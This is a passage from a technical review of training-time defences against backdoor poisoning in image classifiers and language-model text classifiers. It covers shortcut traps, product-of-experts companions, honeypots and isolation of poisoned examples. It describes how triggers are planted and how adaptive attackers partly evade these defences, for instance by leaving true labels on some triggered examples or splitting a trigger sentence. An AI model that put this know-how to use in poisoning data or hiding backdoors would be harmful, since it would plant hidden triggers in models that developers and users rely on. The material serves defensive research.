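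Which branch is favoured also matters less than you would expect from the formula. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two weights, the ASR of the patch attack was still 0% and clean accuracy was 88.78%, about a percentage point below the normal arrangement. Most of the gain over equal fixed weights therefore seems to come from varying the weights between images.

### Keeping the backdoor in the shortcut

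After one epoch of ordinary training, Zhu and colleagues add four loss terms that drive the branches apart. Write *S*ₒ(*x*) and *S*ₕ(*x*) for the features that the branches compute, and cos for the cosine similarity, which is largest when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The first two terms are

$$L_{dpf}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\big(S_o(x),S_h(x)\big)\right],\qquad L_{dpp}=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|P_o(x)-P_h(x)\|_2\right]$$

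The feature term, *L*_dpf, makes the branches represent an image differently. This is not enough alone, because the shared classifier can learn to map two different representations to the same label. The prediction term, *L*_dpp, makes the predicted probabilities differ too, and it favours confident disagreement over uncertainty. If the shortcut gives "airplane" a probability of 1, the distance between the two predictions is 0.95 when the main branch gives all ten classes equal probability, and √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible value, when it gives "ship" a probability of 1.

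The developer does not know which images carry a trigger, so both loss terms apply to all of them. On a clean image of a frog, the classification loss keeps the main branch's prediction at "frog", so the shortcut's prediction has to change. In practice, the shortcut soon labels nearly every image as the target class, and its accuracy on clean images drops to about 10%. On an image of a frog with a trigger patch, the shortcut already predicts "airplane" with high confidence, so the main branch's prediction shifts to some other label.

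This can go wrong if the shortcut has not yet learned the trigger reliably. Two branches also disagree when the main branch predicts "airplane" for a patched frog and the shortcut predicts something else. The remaining terms make such an exchange harder by comparing each branch with the previous epoch. For each label *k*, a branch's prototype is the average of the features that it computed in the previous epoch for the training images with that label:

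$$c_b^{k}=\operatorname{mean}\big\{\tilde S_b(x)\,:\,x\text{ has label }k\big\},\qquad b\in\{o,h\}$$

Here *b* stands for either branch, and the tilde marks the branch as it was one epoch earlier. Storing one average per label takes much less memory than storing the features of every image. For an image with the label *y*, the two terms are

$$L_g=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\big(S_o(x),c_h^y\big)+\cos\big(S_h(x),c_o^y\big)\right],\qquad L_h=-\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\big(S_h(x),c_h^y\big)\right]$$

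*L*_g pushes each branch away from what the other had learned, and *L*ₕ keeps the shortcut close to what it had learned itself. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about half of the CIFAR-10 images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger, so the shortcut's prototype for that label largely represents triggered images. The full loss is

$$L=L_c+L_g+L_h+L_{dpf}+\alpha L_{dpp}$$

where *L*_c is the classification loss on the combined prediction and *α* sets the strength of the prediction term.

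Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the two branches disagreed about a patched image. The shortcut gave "airplane" a probability of 99.999%, with an entropy of about 0.0001. The main branch predicted "ship" with even higher confidence. Its entropy was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the formula gave it a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The combined prediction was "airplane", which matched the poisoned label, so the classification loss was almost zero and no longer pushed the main branch toward the backdoor. After training, the developer deletes the shortcut and keeps the main branch and the classifier, which together have the same structure as the original network.

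### What happens to triggered images afterwards

The main branch is certain about "ship", but Zhu and colleagues describe that class as incorrect and report that the branch often predicts arbitrary labels other than the target. The four terms push the main branch away from "airplane" on triggered images, but none pushes it toward the true label.

The reported ASR also suggests that the main branch learned that a patch means "not an airplane". Under the patch attack, the defended WRN-16-1 had a clean accuracy of 89.85% and an ASR of 0.00%. A network with that accuracy that ignored the patch would be expected to mislabel about 100 of the 9,000 patched images as airplanes. Zhu and colleagues do not report triggered accuracy, so an attacker may still be able to cause errors with the trigger, although they can no longer choose the label.

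*Trap and Replace* may do better on this point, since its stem grouped triggered automobiles with clean ones and its new head was trained without the trigger. But Wang and colleagues did not report triggered accuracy either.

The pressure against the target label also affects clean images. In networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with their defence, accuracy on real airplanes was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% in a network trained on clean data. The other nine classes lost about half a percentage point on average. Accuracy falls on airplanes because the shortcut gives them their correct label, and the prediction term then pushes the main branch away from that label. The entropy weights limit the damage because the main branch stays less certain than the shortcut on these images, so it keeps the larger weight and continues to learn from them.

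### Results and sensitivity to design

On CIFAR-10, Trapping and Removing reduced ResNet-18's average ASR over ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%. The highest remaining ASR was 1.86%, for WaNet. On the German road signs, with WRN-16-1 and seven attacks, the average ASR fell from 91.29% to 0.07% and clean accuracy from 96.90% to 96.14%. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR after the defense was 0.01% over five attacks.

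Zhu and colleagues' defence loses much less accuracy than Wang and colleagues' *Trap and Replace*. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, it lost 0.4 points on average, while *Trap and Replace* lost 5.6. The two papers used different sets of attacks, and neither compared the defences directly. Still, an obvious cause of the difference is that the main branch learns to classify from all 50,000 training images, while a replacement head learns from 2,500. Training took 1,332 seconds with the shortcut and 1,052 without it. The six other training-time defences that Zhu and colleagues timed took between 2,159 and 13,691 seconds.

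The defence also worked at a poisoning rate as low as 1%, keeping the ASR of the patch and blended attacks close to zero, although clean accuracy was somewhat lower. Zhu and colleagues think accuracy fell because a weak backdoor is harder to tell apart from easily learned clean features, so the shortcut also learns some of those features.

The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1 show that all four loss terms were necessary. "Input-specific" refers to the attack that gives each image its own trigger.

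| Extra losses | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Input-specific | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91% | 98.46% | 92.92% | 85.86% | 76.80% |
| All except the prediction term *L*_dpp | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% |
| All except the feature term *L*_dpf | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% |
| All except *L*_g | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% |
| All except *L*ₕ | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% |
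| All four | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% |

The prediction term matters most, since the defence fails against every attack without it. Against a blended trigger, that term is nearly enough on its own. Against WaNet and the input-specific attack, removing any one term brings the ASR back above 65%. Both attacks include triggered images with true labels, which make the shortcut learn the backdoor more slowly and give the main branch time to learn it too.

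The same two attacks are sensitive to the size of the shortcut. Against WaNet, the ASR was 81.71% with one block, 1.33% with the standard two and 80.41% with three. Against the input-specific attack, it was 86.34%, 1.06% and 65.16%. The one-block shortcut could not learn the trigger well enough. The three-block shortcut learned it quickly, but because it was so confident, most of the weight stayed with the main branch, which kept learning from the poisoned images. Patch and blended attacks failed at all three sizes.

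Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with the standard shortcut and adjusting it when a new attack appears. But a developer can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, or infer it from clean accuracy, which under WaNet was 88.00% with one block, 88.90% with two and 88.54% with three. The strength of the prediction term, *α*, is similarly hard to set. A value of 1 worked on CIFAR-10, but on the road signs the defence kept failing until *α* reached 2, and Zhu and colleagues had to lower it again over the first 50 epochs to recover clean accuracy. The rule for the shortcut's length did carry over to other networks. WaNet's ASR was below 2% on ResNet-18 and on a variant of it, and 0.00% on the road signs with WRN-16-1. The standard size therefore probably suits more than one experiment, but it leaves little margin for error against complex triggers.

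### Attackers who know about the trap

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test them against adaptive attackers, who know the defence. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When Abad and colleagues retested selected defences on harder datasets and against adaptive, stealthy attacks, performance fell substantially. Both trap papers include an adaptive attack, but the attacks differ in strength.

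Wang and colleagues reasoned that an informed attacker would try to plant the backdoor in the stem, where replacing the head would not remove it. They used the latent backdoor attack, an existing method that targets hidden layers instead of the output, to plant the backdoor at three depths. With a new head but no reconstruction task, the ASR was between 84.65% and 93.64%. Adding the task reduced it to between 0.68% and 4.56%.

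This test is fairly weak because the attack was not designed with reconstruction in mind. Other researchers had designed it to survive transfer learning, so it does target the right part of the network. A better-informed attacker would look for a trigger that the stem can reconstruct and that also produces strong features of the target class. The reconstruction loss does not rule this out, because it only requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the picture, and they can contain other signals too.

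Zhu and colleagues designed three attacks against the assumptions of their own defence. The attacker has the clean data, knows the architecture and can alter the training set, but cannot interfere with training. In all three attacks, the attacker trains a substitute network and uses it to compute a separate, invisible perturbation for each poisoned image, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range.

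The first attack makes the substitute network as uncertain as possible about poisoned images, so that they should take longer to learn and the shortcut should no longer learn them first. It had an ASR of 99.99% on an undefended ResNet-18 and 0% on the defended one. In the second attack, the attacker builds a copy of the two-branch network and chooses perturbations that stop the copy's shortcut from predicting the target label. This largely worked in the copy, where the ASR was 55.59% in the shortcut and 99.84% in the main branch. But when the defender trained a new network on the same data, the shortcut still learned the poisoned images first, and the final ASR was 0.01%. The third attack, the feature-matching one described in the previous section, left more of the backdoor in the main branch than the other two, but the ASR was still only 1.90%.

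These tests are more demanding than the latent backdoor attack because each one targets a step that the defence relies on. However, all three perturbations depend on a single substitute network, which the attacker trained for only ten epochs with three update steps at a time. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor transfer to a network with new random weights. The results therefore show that triggers made this way transfer badly, but they are weaker evidence about triggers that any small network would find hard to learn.

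An attacker could make such triggers without a substitute network by changing which labels the triggered images carry. WaNet already does this with its extra distorted images, and the input-specific attack does it with an extra 10% of the training set. These are the attacks that succeeded whenever the defence lacked one loss term or had the wrong shortcut size. Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% but not the share of these extra images. A higher share would be a natural next test. Source-specific and all-to-all attacks would be too, since every trigger in the attacks they tested led to one target label.

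### Who can use a trap

Both defences require the developer to control training and to install the trap before it starts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *Trap and Replace* works only for a defender who has both the training set and clean images. Trapping and Removing does not need clean images, but neither method can repair a finished model whose training data are unavailable.

Attackers who control training are also out of scope, since they would have no reason to install a trap. Zhu and colleagues leave these attacks to future work and expect that the more complex ones may be hard for a shortcut to capture.

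In a common case between these two, a developer downloads a pretrained network and fine-tunes it on somebody else's data. Trapping and Removing works here if the backdoor is only in the new data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and the shortcut reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.01% for a white square and 0.14% for a black line. With a trap first designed for language models, the ASR was 8.81% and 10.81%, respectively. They also fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on the full ImageNet dataset, where the ASR of the patch attack fell to between 0.08% and 0.76% at a poisoning rate of 10%. The pretrained network was clean in all these experiments. If it already contained a backdoor, the main branch would have it from the first step, so the shortcut could not learn it first.

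## Letting a weaker companion model absorb the backdoor

A trap can also be a separate, weaker model that the developer trains alongside the main model. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for text classifiers, which developers usually build by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled examples. The weaker model learns the trigger, and its confidence on triggered examples reduces how much the main model learns from them. The two models form an ensemble during training, but the developer deploys only the main one.

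### Multiplying the two models' predictions

The technique comes from work on misleading cues in ordinary datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes it as lowering the weight of training examples that a weak model already predicts confidently. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to backdoors as Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE). DPoE's weak model, called the trigger-only model, consists of the first few layers of the language model being fine-tuned.

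Let *p* be the main model's probabilities for the possible labels and *b* the trigger-only model's. Training uses the combined prediction

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(\log p+\beta\log b),\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how much the trigger-only model counts. The loss is −log *p̂*ᵧ for an example with the label *y*, and its derivative with respect to the main model's score for that label is *p̂*ᵧ − 1. In ordinary training it would be *p*ᵧ − 1.

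Suppose an attacker inserts "cf" into a negative film review and labels it "positive". The trigger-only model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" 99%, while the main model is still undecided at 50%. With *β* = 1,

$$\hat p_{\text{positive}}=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01}=0.99$$

The gradient on the main model's score has a size of 0.01, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training, so the main model learns about a fiftieth as much from this review. With *β* = 2, the gradient would be 0.0001. When the trigger-only model gives both labels 50% on a clean review, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, so the main model learns as usual.

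Multiplying the two models' predictions protects the main model better than averaging them, which is what the shortcut for image networks does. With an equal average of the same two predictions, the main model's gradient would be about 0.17 instead of 0.01.

The developer must remove the trigger-only model before deployment, because the two models' combined prediction can still follow the trigger. Suppose that, for a negative review containing the trigger, the trained main model assigns "positive" a probability of only 10% and the trigger-only model assigns it 99%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalizing gives "positive" a probability of 92%.

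DPoE relies on the weaker model learning the backdoor first, because its formula does not ensure this. With *β* = 1, both models receive the same signal, and whichever learns the trigger first leaves little for the other to learn.

### Dealing with the false labels

An undefended model can account for the attacker's false labels by learning the trigger. DPoE's main model cannot, so the negative review labelled "positive" looks to it like an ordinary labelling mistake. Some gradient from these mistakes still gets through. Liu and colleagues therefore tried four methods for training on unreliable labels:

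- R-Drop runs the main model twice on each text, switching off different random neurons each time, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a loss term that treats the model's prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.
- Reweighting further reduces the weight of examples that the trigger-only model predicts confidently.

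The effect was clearest on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics. Under a rare-word attack, clean accuracy was 94.47% without a defence, 89.76% with the product alone and 94.87% with R-Drop added. The product alone lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points when the training data contained no poison, so the false labels probably caused most of the drop under attack. None of the four methods was best in every case.

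Liu and colleagues mainly tested BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. In these tests, they poisoned 5% of the training data when the triggers were rare words or inserted sentences, and 20% when they were syntactic paraphrases or a mixture of all three. On OffensEval, a benchmark for detecting offensive social media posts, DPoE with R-Drop reduced the ASR from at least 98.55% to between 5.01% and 7.59%. Clean accuracy was 83.70% to 84.98%, slightly higher than that of a model trained on clean data. On AG News, the ASR fell to 0.91% for rare words but only to 11.30% for paraphrases, about twice the baseline of 5.23%.

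They also fine-tuned the much larger Llama-2-7B as a classifier. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the ASR fell to between 7.32% and 19.54%, and clean accuracy dropped by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On OffensEval, the ASR fell to 0.00% for both inserted sentences and paraphrases, and accuracy dropped by 2.7 and 3.5 points. BERT models trained on clean data had baseline ASRs of 5% to 6% for these attacks, so zero is suspicious. As with the shortcut for image networks, the main model may have learned to avoid the target label.

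### A honeypot on the lower layers

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) chose where to attach their trap by measuring what a classifier could learn from each layer of a language model. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, using SST-2 movie-review data with 5% poisoned examples. The trigger was either the meaningless word "bb" or a rewriting in biblical style. Classifiers on layers 0 to 4 soon had almost no loss on the poisoned examples but a high loss on clean ones. The lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and syntax, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to judge a review's sentiment.

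The trap's depth in the network matters more than timing. Tang and colleagues found that the full pretrained model learns its task before the backdoor, the reverse of what happens in image networks trained from scratch. They suggest that the upper layers already hold so much information about meaning that the real task is easier to learn than the backdoor. A trap that uses only the first layer's output lacks that information.

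Their honeypot is one transformer layer and an output layer, attached to the model's first layer. It trains with the generalised cross-entropy loss. If *f*ᵧ is the probability that the honeypot gives to an example's label,

$$L_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-f_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{GCE}}=f_y^{\,q}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

where *L*_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log *f*ᵧ. Tang and colleagues set *q* to 0.5, so an example to which the honeypot gives 99% keeps nearly its full gradient, while one at 10% keeps only about a third. The honeypot therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is mostly the poisoned examples.

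It trains alone for one epoch, the warm-up. After that, the main classifier trains too, and the weight of each example depends on the ratio

$$W(x)=\frac{L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{honeypot on }x)}{\text{main classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps}}$$

In the main experiments, the main classifier ignores any example whose ratio is below a threshold *c* = 0.1. For example, if the main classifier's recent average loss is 0.6, it ignores examples on which the honeypot's loss is below 0.06, so the honeypot gives their label a probability above 94%. The two classifiers are combined more loosely than in DPoE because they never produce a joint prediction and the honeypot influences the main classifier only through these weights.

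On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, all four attacks had an ASR of 100% without a defense. The honeypot reduced it to 6.56% for rare words, 7.71% for an inserted sentence, 20.87% for biblical style and 22.90% for syntactic paraphrases. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The best competing defense, which limits how long and how flexibly the model trains, left an ASR of about 60% for biblical style and syntactic paraphrases. Results were similar on IMDB, which has longer film reviews.

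Tang and colleagues don't report a baseline attack success rate (ASR). Liu and colleagues' clean BERT model labelled 25.22% of paraphrased SST-2 reviews as the target class, so the honeypot's 22.90% ASR may be mostly ordinary classification error. That explanation is less convincing for OLID, the collection of posts behind OffensEval, where the ASR was 28.40% with the honeypot and 5.33% for Liu and colleagues' clean model. The comparison is rough because the baseline depends on which label the attacker targets.

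They also tried attacks designed to make poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn, using the trigger sentence "I watched a 3D movie". Lowering the poisoning rate as far as the attack allowed gave an ASR of 7.56%. Using only three random words of the sentence in each poisoned training example, but the full sentence in test inputs, gave 10.23%. Leaving the true label on half the triggered examples gave 18.31%, and combining all three changes gave 24.90%. An attacker who knows about the defense can recover part of the backdoor's effect, even with a simple trigger.

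### Several companions for several triggers

An attacker can use several kinds of trigger in one dataset, and a single small model may learn only some of them. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, replaced DPoE's trigger-only model with four. A small gating network gives each of them a weight *g*ⱼ for each text, and the weights add up to one:

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\log p+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{4}g_j\log b^{\,j}\Big)$$

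The defence, Nested Product of Experts (NPoE), also prepares the four models in advance. The developer adds their own triggers to some of the texts in a small clean set and trains each model to recognise one kind of trigger. They don't need to know the attacker's trigger, but they have to guess its type.

Graf and colleagues poisoned BERT-base's training data with a mix of three kinds of trigger (rare words, an inserted sentence and syntactic paraphrases), then added a fourth, a change of writing style. TREC is a set of questions in six categories. The first column of attack success rates (ASRs) is for a model trained on clean data, and the next is for Graf and colleagues' own implementation of DPoE with R-Drop.

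| Dataset and mixture | Baseline ASR | DPoE | NPoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, three triggers | 17.5% | 34.6% | 26.0% |
| OffensEval, three triggers | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| TREC, three triggers | 3.4% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| SST-2, four triggers | 16.8% | 53.7% | 44.7% |
| OffensEval, four triggers | 1.0% | 51.1% | 43.6% |
| TREC, four triggers | 6.4% | 85.2% | 10.8% |

Without a defence, the ASR was between 86.2% and 100%. NPoE's clean accuracy was at most 2.8 points below that of the clean-trained model, and training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The extra companions helped in every row, but mostly by modest amounts. A mixture of triggers that included a style trigger still succeeded more than 40% of the time on two datasets.

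### Why complex triggers get through

Graf and colleagues argue that one small model may be unable to learn a mixture of word-level and sentence-level triggers. In their tests on SST-2, making the trigger-only models deeper slightly reduced the ASR, as this explanation predicts. But the results for single triggers fit this explanation less neatly. The next table gives the ASR on SST-2 with BERT-base.

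| Trigger | Clean-trained model | DPoE, Liu and colleagues | DPoE, Graf and colleagues | NPoE | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 8.3–11.2% | 6.1% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 10.9–21.9% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Syntactic paraphrase | 25.2–27.2% | 23.0% | 90.6% | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| Writing style | 17.4% | not tested | 85.1% | 61.3% | 25.9% |

The two papers report very different results for DPoE on paraphrases, although both used BERT-base, R-Drop and a 20% poisoning rate. One trigger-only model was evidently enough in the first paper, so DPoE's failure in the second may come from other differences in settings. The honeypot, which is also a single small model, did much better against style triggers than either product method.

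The order of training may matter more than the companion's size. DPoE trains both models together from the start, so the main model can pick up a trigger that the small one learns slowly, whereas the honeypot gets a head start. When Tang and colleagues shortened that head start to 200 steps on SST-2, even a rare-word attack still had an ASR of 100%, compared with 8.64% at 400 steps. This comparison is inconclusive because the honeypot was tested against paraphrase and style attacks at a poisoning rate of only 5%. With RoBERTa-base, its ASR for the style trigger rose from 20.87% at that rate to 28.70% at 12.5%.

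Preparing the companions doesn't reliably solve the problem either. NPoE's attack success rate for paraphrases on TREC was 4.2% with the preparatory training and 99.8% without it. On SST-2, the rate was higher with the preparation (40.0%) than without it (12.9%). Graf and colleagues suggest that what a companion learns from one trigger may transfer poorly to another of the same type.

### Easy examples and blind tuning

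A weak model can also be confident about clean text. If DPoE's trigger-only model gives "positive" 90% for a genuine review that calls a film wonderful, a main model that gives each label 50% receives a gradient of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Down-weighting such examples could make the main model worse at using helpful cues, but Liu and colleagues found little sign of this. On unpoisoned versions of their three datasets, DPoE with R-Drop changed clean accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.6 points. The main model presumably learns enough from the examples that are difficult for its companion.

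The honeypot is more sensitive to its threshold *c* because it drops examples entirely. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy on SST-2 from 93.71% to 83.54%, and raising it to 0.8 reduced accuracy to 67.10%. When the main classifier's average loss is 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 discards every example whose label the honeypot gives a probability above about 62%, including a lot of clean text. The ASR rose to 30.28% at this threshold, but a classifier that makes so many mistakes would probably reach that without a backdoor.

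A threshold that is too low is more dangerous, because the developer cannot see the damage. At *c* = 0.05, clean accuracy was 93.57%, almost the same as at 0.1, but the ASR was 34.57% instead of 6.52%. Similarly, a developer choosing the warm-up length by clean accuracy would have preferred 200 steps (94.72%), which left the backdoor intact, to 400 steps (94.50%), which removed most of it. Tang and colleagues used one threshold and one epoch of warm-up for all their datasets and language models, so a developer can start from those values but has no direct way to check them on new data.

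Liu and colleagues propose a way to choose settings without known poisoned examples. After training, the developer collects examples whose labels get near-certain probability from the trigger-only model but less than, say, 20% from the main model. These are probably poisoned, and examples with the opposite pattern are probably clean. With good settings, the main model predicts the given labels for the probably clean examples but not for the probably poisoned ones.

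This check is partly circular. In a two-class task, a main model that gives a label less than 20% probability always predicts the other one, so it will reject every label in a group that it helped to select. Graf and colleagues point out a related problem with mixed triggers: if the companions learn only one of three triggers, the suspected group contains only that one, and the defence looks better than it is. They also compare how many examples each setting flags, because an unusually low share may mean that some triggers were missed. But the developer doesn't know the true poisoning rate, so the comparison won't reveal a trigger that every setting misses.

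### Models that generate text

All these experiments, including those on Llama-2, concern classification. Liu and colleagues expect that DPoE would need substantial changes to work for text generation. One likely obstacle is that a generative model predicts one word or word fragment at a time, and even a weak companion predicts much ordinary grammar with confidence. Multiplying the two models' predictions could then keep the main model from learning part of the language, which would be lost when the developer discards the companion.

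Two other papers give further reasons for caution. Li and Kim (2026) found that language models trained to follow instructions store backdoor associations redundantly across many layers. They studied backdoors that a model had already learned, so their finding doesn't rule out a small companion learning the trigger first. But it does mean that the main model has many places to store any part of the backdoor the companion doesn't absorb. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites evidence that defences applied during fine-tuning fail to prevent backdoor attacks in practice, and proposes rewriting the training data beforehand. It describes such defences as relying on clean examples, which DPoE and the honeypot don't need, so its criticism may not apply fully to them.

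*RepGuard* isolates backdoors in generative models without a companion model. It looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal representations, then trains a mask to separate them from the features the task needs. In tests on attacks that make a model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones, it reduced the ASR by nearly 80% on average across four types of attack, with little change on clean data.

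## Isolating poisoned examples during training

The honeypot for text classifiers skips examples that a small model learns too easily, and the set of skipped examples changes during training. A developer can instead make a fixed list of suspicious training examples and use it to remove the backdoor. Later work of this kind builds on the method introduced in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which needs neither a second model nor a clean set.

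In an initial test on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, WRN-16-1's training loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones under all nine attacks. In six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster under stronger attacks.

Picking out the images with the lowest loss works badly. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average for poisoned images is low, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. Training longer before picking them doesn't help, because many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. When Li and colleagues took the lowest 1% at that point in a patch attack, only 26% of those images were poisoned.

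### Holding clean examples at a threshold

Their solution is a loss function that stops the network from learning any example too well. Write ℓ(*x*, *y*) for the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the label *y*, and *γ* for a threshold. The new loss, local gradient ascent, is

$$L_{LGA}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x,y)-\gamma\big)\cdot\ell(x,y)\right]$$

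Training lowers an example's loss as usual until it falls below the threshold *γ*, where the sign becomes negative and training raises the loss again. Li and colleagues set *γ* to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the example's label.

When a clean picture of a frog has a loss of 0.6, the network gives "frog" a probability of 55%, and training pushes that probability up. If the next step brings the loss down to 0.4 (a probability of 67%), the sign flips and training pushes the probability back down, so the loss hovers around the threshold.

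The same rule applies to a frog with a patch and the label "airplane", but the network learns the trigger so fast that the loss can drop far below the threshold before the rule takes effect. At a loss of, say, 0.01, the probability of "airplane" is 99%. The gradient on that label's score is one minus the probability, so it is only 0.01 for this image, compared with 0.33 for the clean frog at a loss of 0.4. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in loss to the speed of learning. The tiny gradient probably explains why the loss doesn't rise back to the threshold.

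When this loss was used against patch attacks on CIFAR-10, the German road signs and a subset of ImageNet, all of the isolated 1% were poisoned examples. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well for isolation, but training was less stable at 1.5. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which compared the method with its own, warns that a small threshold may not suppress the backdoor and a large one can hold back learning on clean images. It tried six values and reported the best defensive result, but a developer who cannot measure the ASR could not choose a threshold this way.

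### Unlearning from 500 images

On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% is 500 images. After isolating them, Li and colleagues trained the network on the whole dataset for another 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. For the last 20 epochs they used a different loss, where *D*_b is the isolated set and *D*_c is everything else:

$$L_{GGA}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\left[\ell(x,y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\left[\ell(x,y)\right]$$

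Minimising it raises the loss on the isolated images, which weakens the link from the trigger to "airplane". At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in *D*_c and still reinforce that link. But each term is an average over its own set, so an isolated image counts 99 times as much as an image in *D*_c. The 500 isolated images have a total weight of 1, compared with 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09, for the poisoned images left in *D*_c.

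The average ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%, but only the defended networks were trained with image augmentation (random crops and flips, for example), so the gain may not come from the defence. The ASR remained highest for a composite attack that builds its trigger from features of ordinary classes (29.81%), the input-specific attack (18.46%) and the blended attack (16.23%).

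Li and colleagues also tried ten other ways of using the 500 isolated images in the patch attack, such as shuffling their labels or dropping them and retraining from scratch. All ten left the ASR above 99.9%, because removing a tenth of the poison still leaves enough in the training set for the attack to work.

### Giving triggered images a label of their own

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because −log *p* has no upper limit. Two later defences let the network keep recognising the trigger but link the trigger to an extra label outside the original task, such as an eleventh class on CIFAR-10.

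*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that many defences wrongly expect poisoned examples to be outliers, since some closely resemble ordinary data. Its method, ESTI, has two stages. First, the developer uses deliberately backdoored models and a benign model to split the training set into clean and poisoned subsets. This presumably works because the models disagree about poisoned examples. For a patched frog labelled "airplane", a backdoored model agrees with the label and a benign one does not. Second, the developer moves the poisoned subset into the extra class and trains a model on the result. An image with the trigger should then get the extra label instead of the attacker's target.

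Zhu and colleagues tested ESTI with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data as seed examples. Its ASR averaged 7.95% over ten attacks but ranged from 0.00% for the patch attack to 64.54% for the blended one. Clean accuracy was at least 87% under eight of the attacks but averaged only about 52% under the other two, so it must have dropped sharply under at least one of them. The need for seed examples is another drawback. *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* objects that high-performing defences often rely on clean seeds, which privacy concerns and scarce data can make unavailable.

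Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CSC*, find the poisoned examples without seeds. Their defence, Cluster Segregation Concealment, works as follows:

1. The developer trains the network normally. After each of the first ten epochs, they record the features that its second-to-last layer computes for every training image. An algorithm called t-SNE then maps the features into a few dimensions, keeping similar images close together.
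2. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups the images that lie in dense regions. The developer doesn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.
3. A cluster is suspicious if it is not the largest and contains either a single label or all of them. Every image that falls into a suspicious cluster in any of the ten epochs goes on the list.
4. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the developer gives the listed images the extra label, freezes all layers except the last and retrains that one for ten epochs.

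The two conditions in the third step fit two kinds of attack. A trigger with one target label should produce a cluster with one label, while an all-to-all attack should produce a cluster with every label. This may explain one of the largest gaps between this method and Anti-Backdoor Learning. Against a patch attack that Shi and colleagues describe as having several targets, Anti-Backdoor Learning left an ASR of 75.45%, and only 1.9% of the images it isolated were poisoned. Cluster Segregation Concealment reduced the ASR to 0.00%. Li and colleagues reported an ASR of 3.04% for Anti-Backdoor Learning, their own method, against a patch with a single target.

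Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new defence reduced the average ASR from 96.55% to 0.02% and average clean accuracy from 94.66% to 94.37%. On CIFAR-100, the road signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the average ASR was at most 0.19%. Training took 35 minutes instead of 29.

An ASR this far below the baseline is expected, since triggered images go to the extra class. The network still doesn't give a patched frog its true label, and an attacker can use the trigger to prevent it from giving a useful answer. However, the extra label flags the image, so software can reject it or pass it to a person. The arbitrary wrong labels that remain with Zhu and colleagues' trap don't flag the image in this way.

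Shi and colleagues' clustering rule relies on clean images gathering in dominant clusters early in training. Once a network separates the ten classes well, each class could form a one-label cluster and look suspicious. This evidently didn't happen in their experiments, which trained networks from scratch, but a pretrained network might reach that point within the first epochs.

### Missed poison and wrongly isolated images

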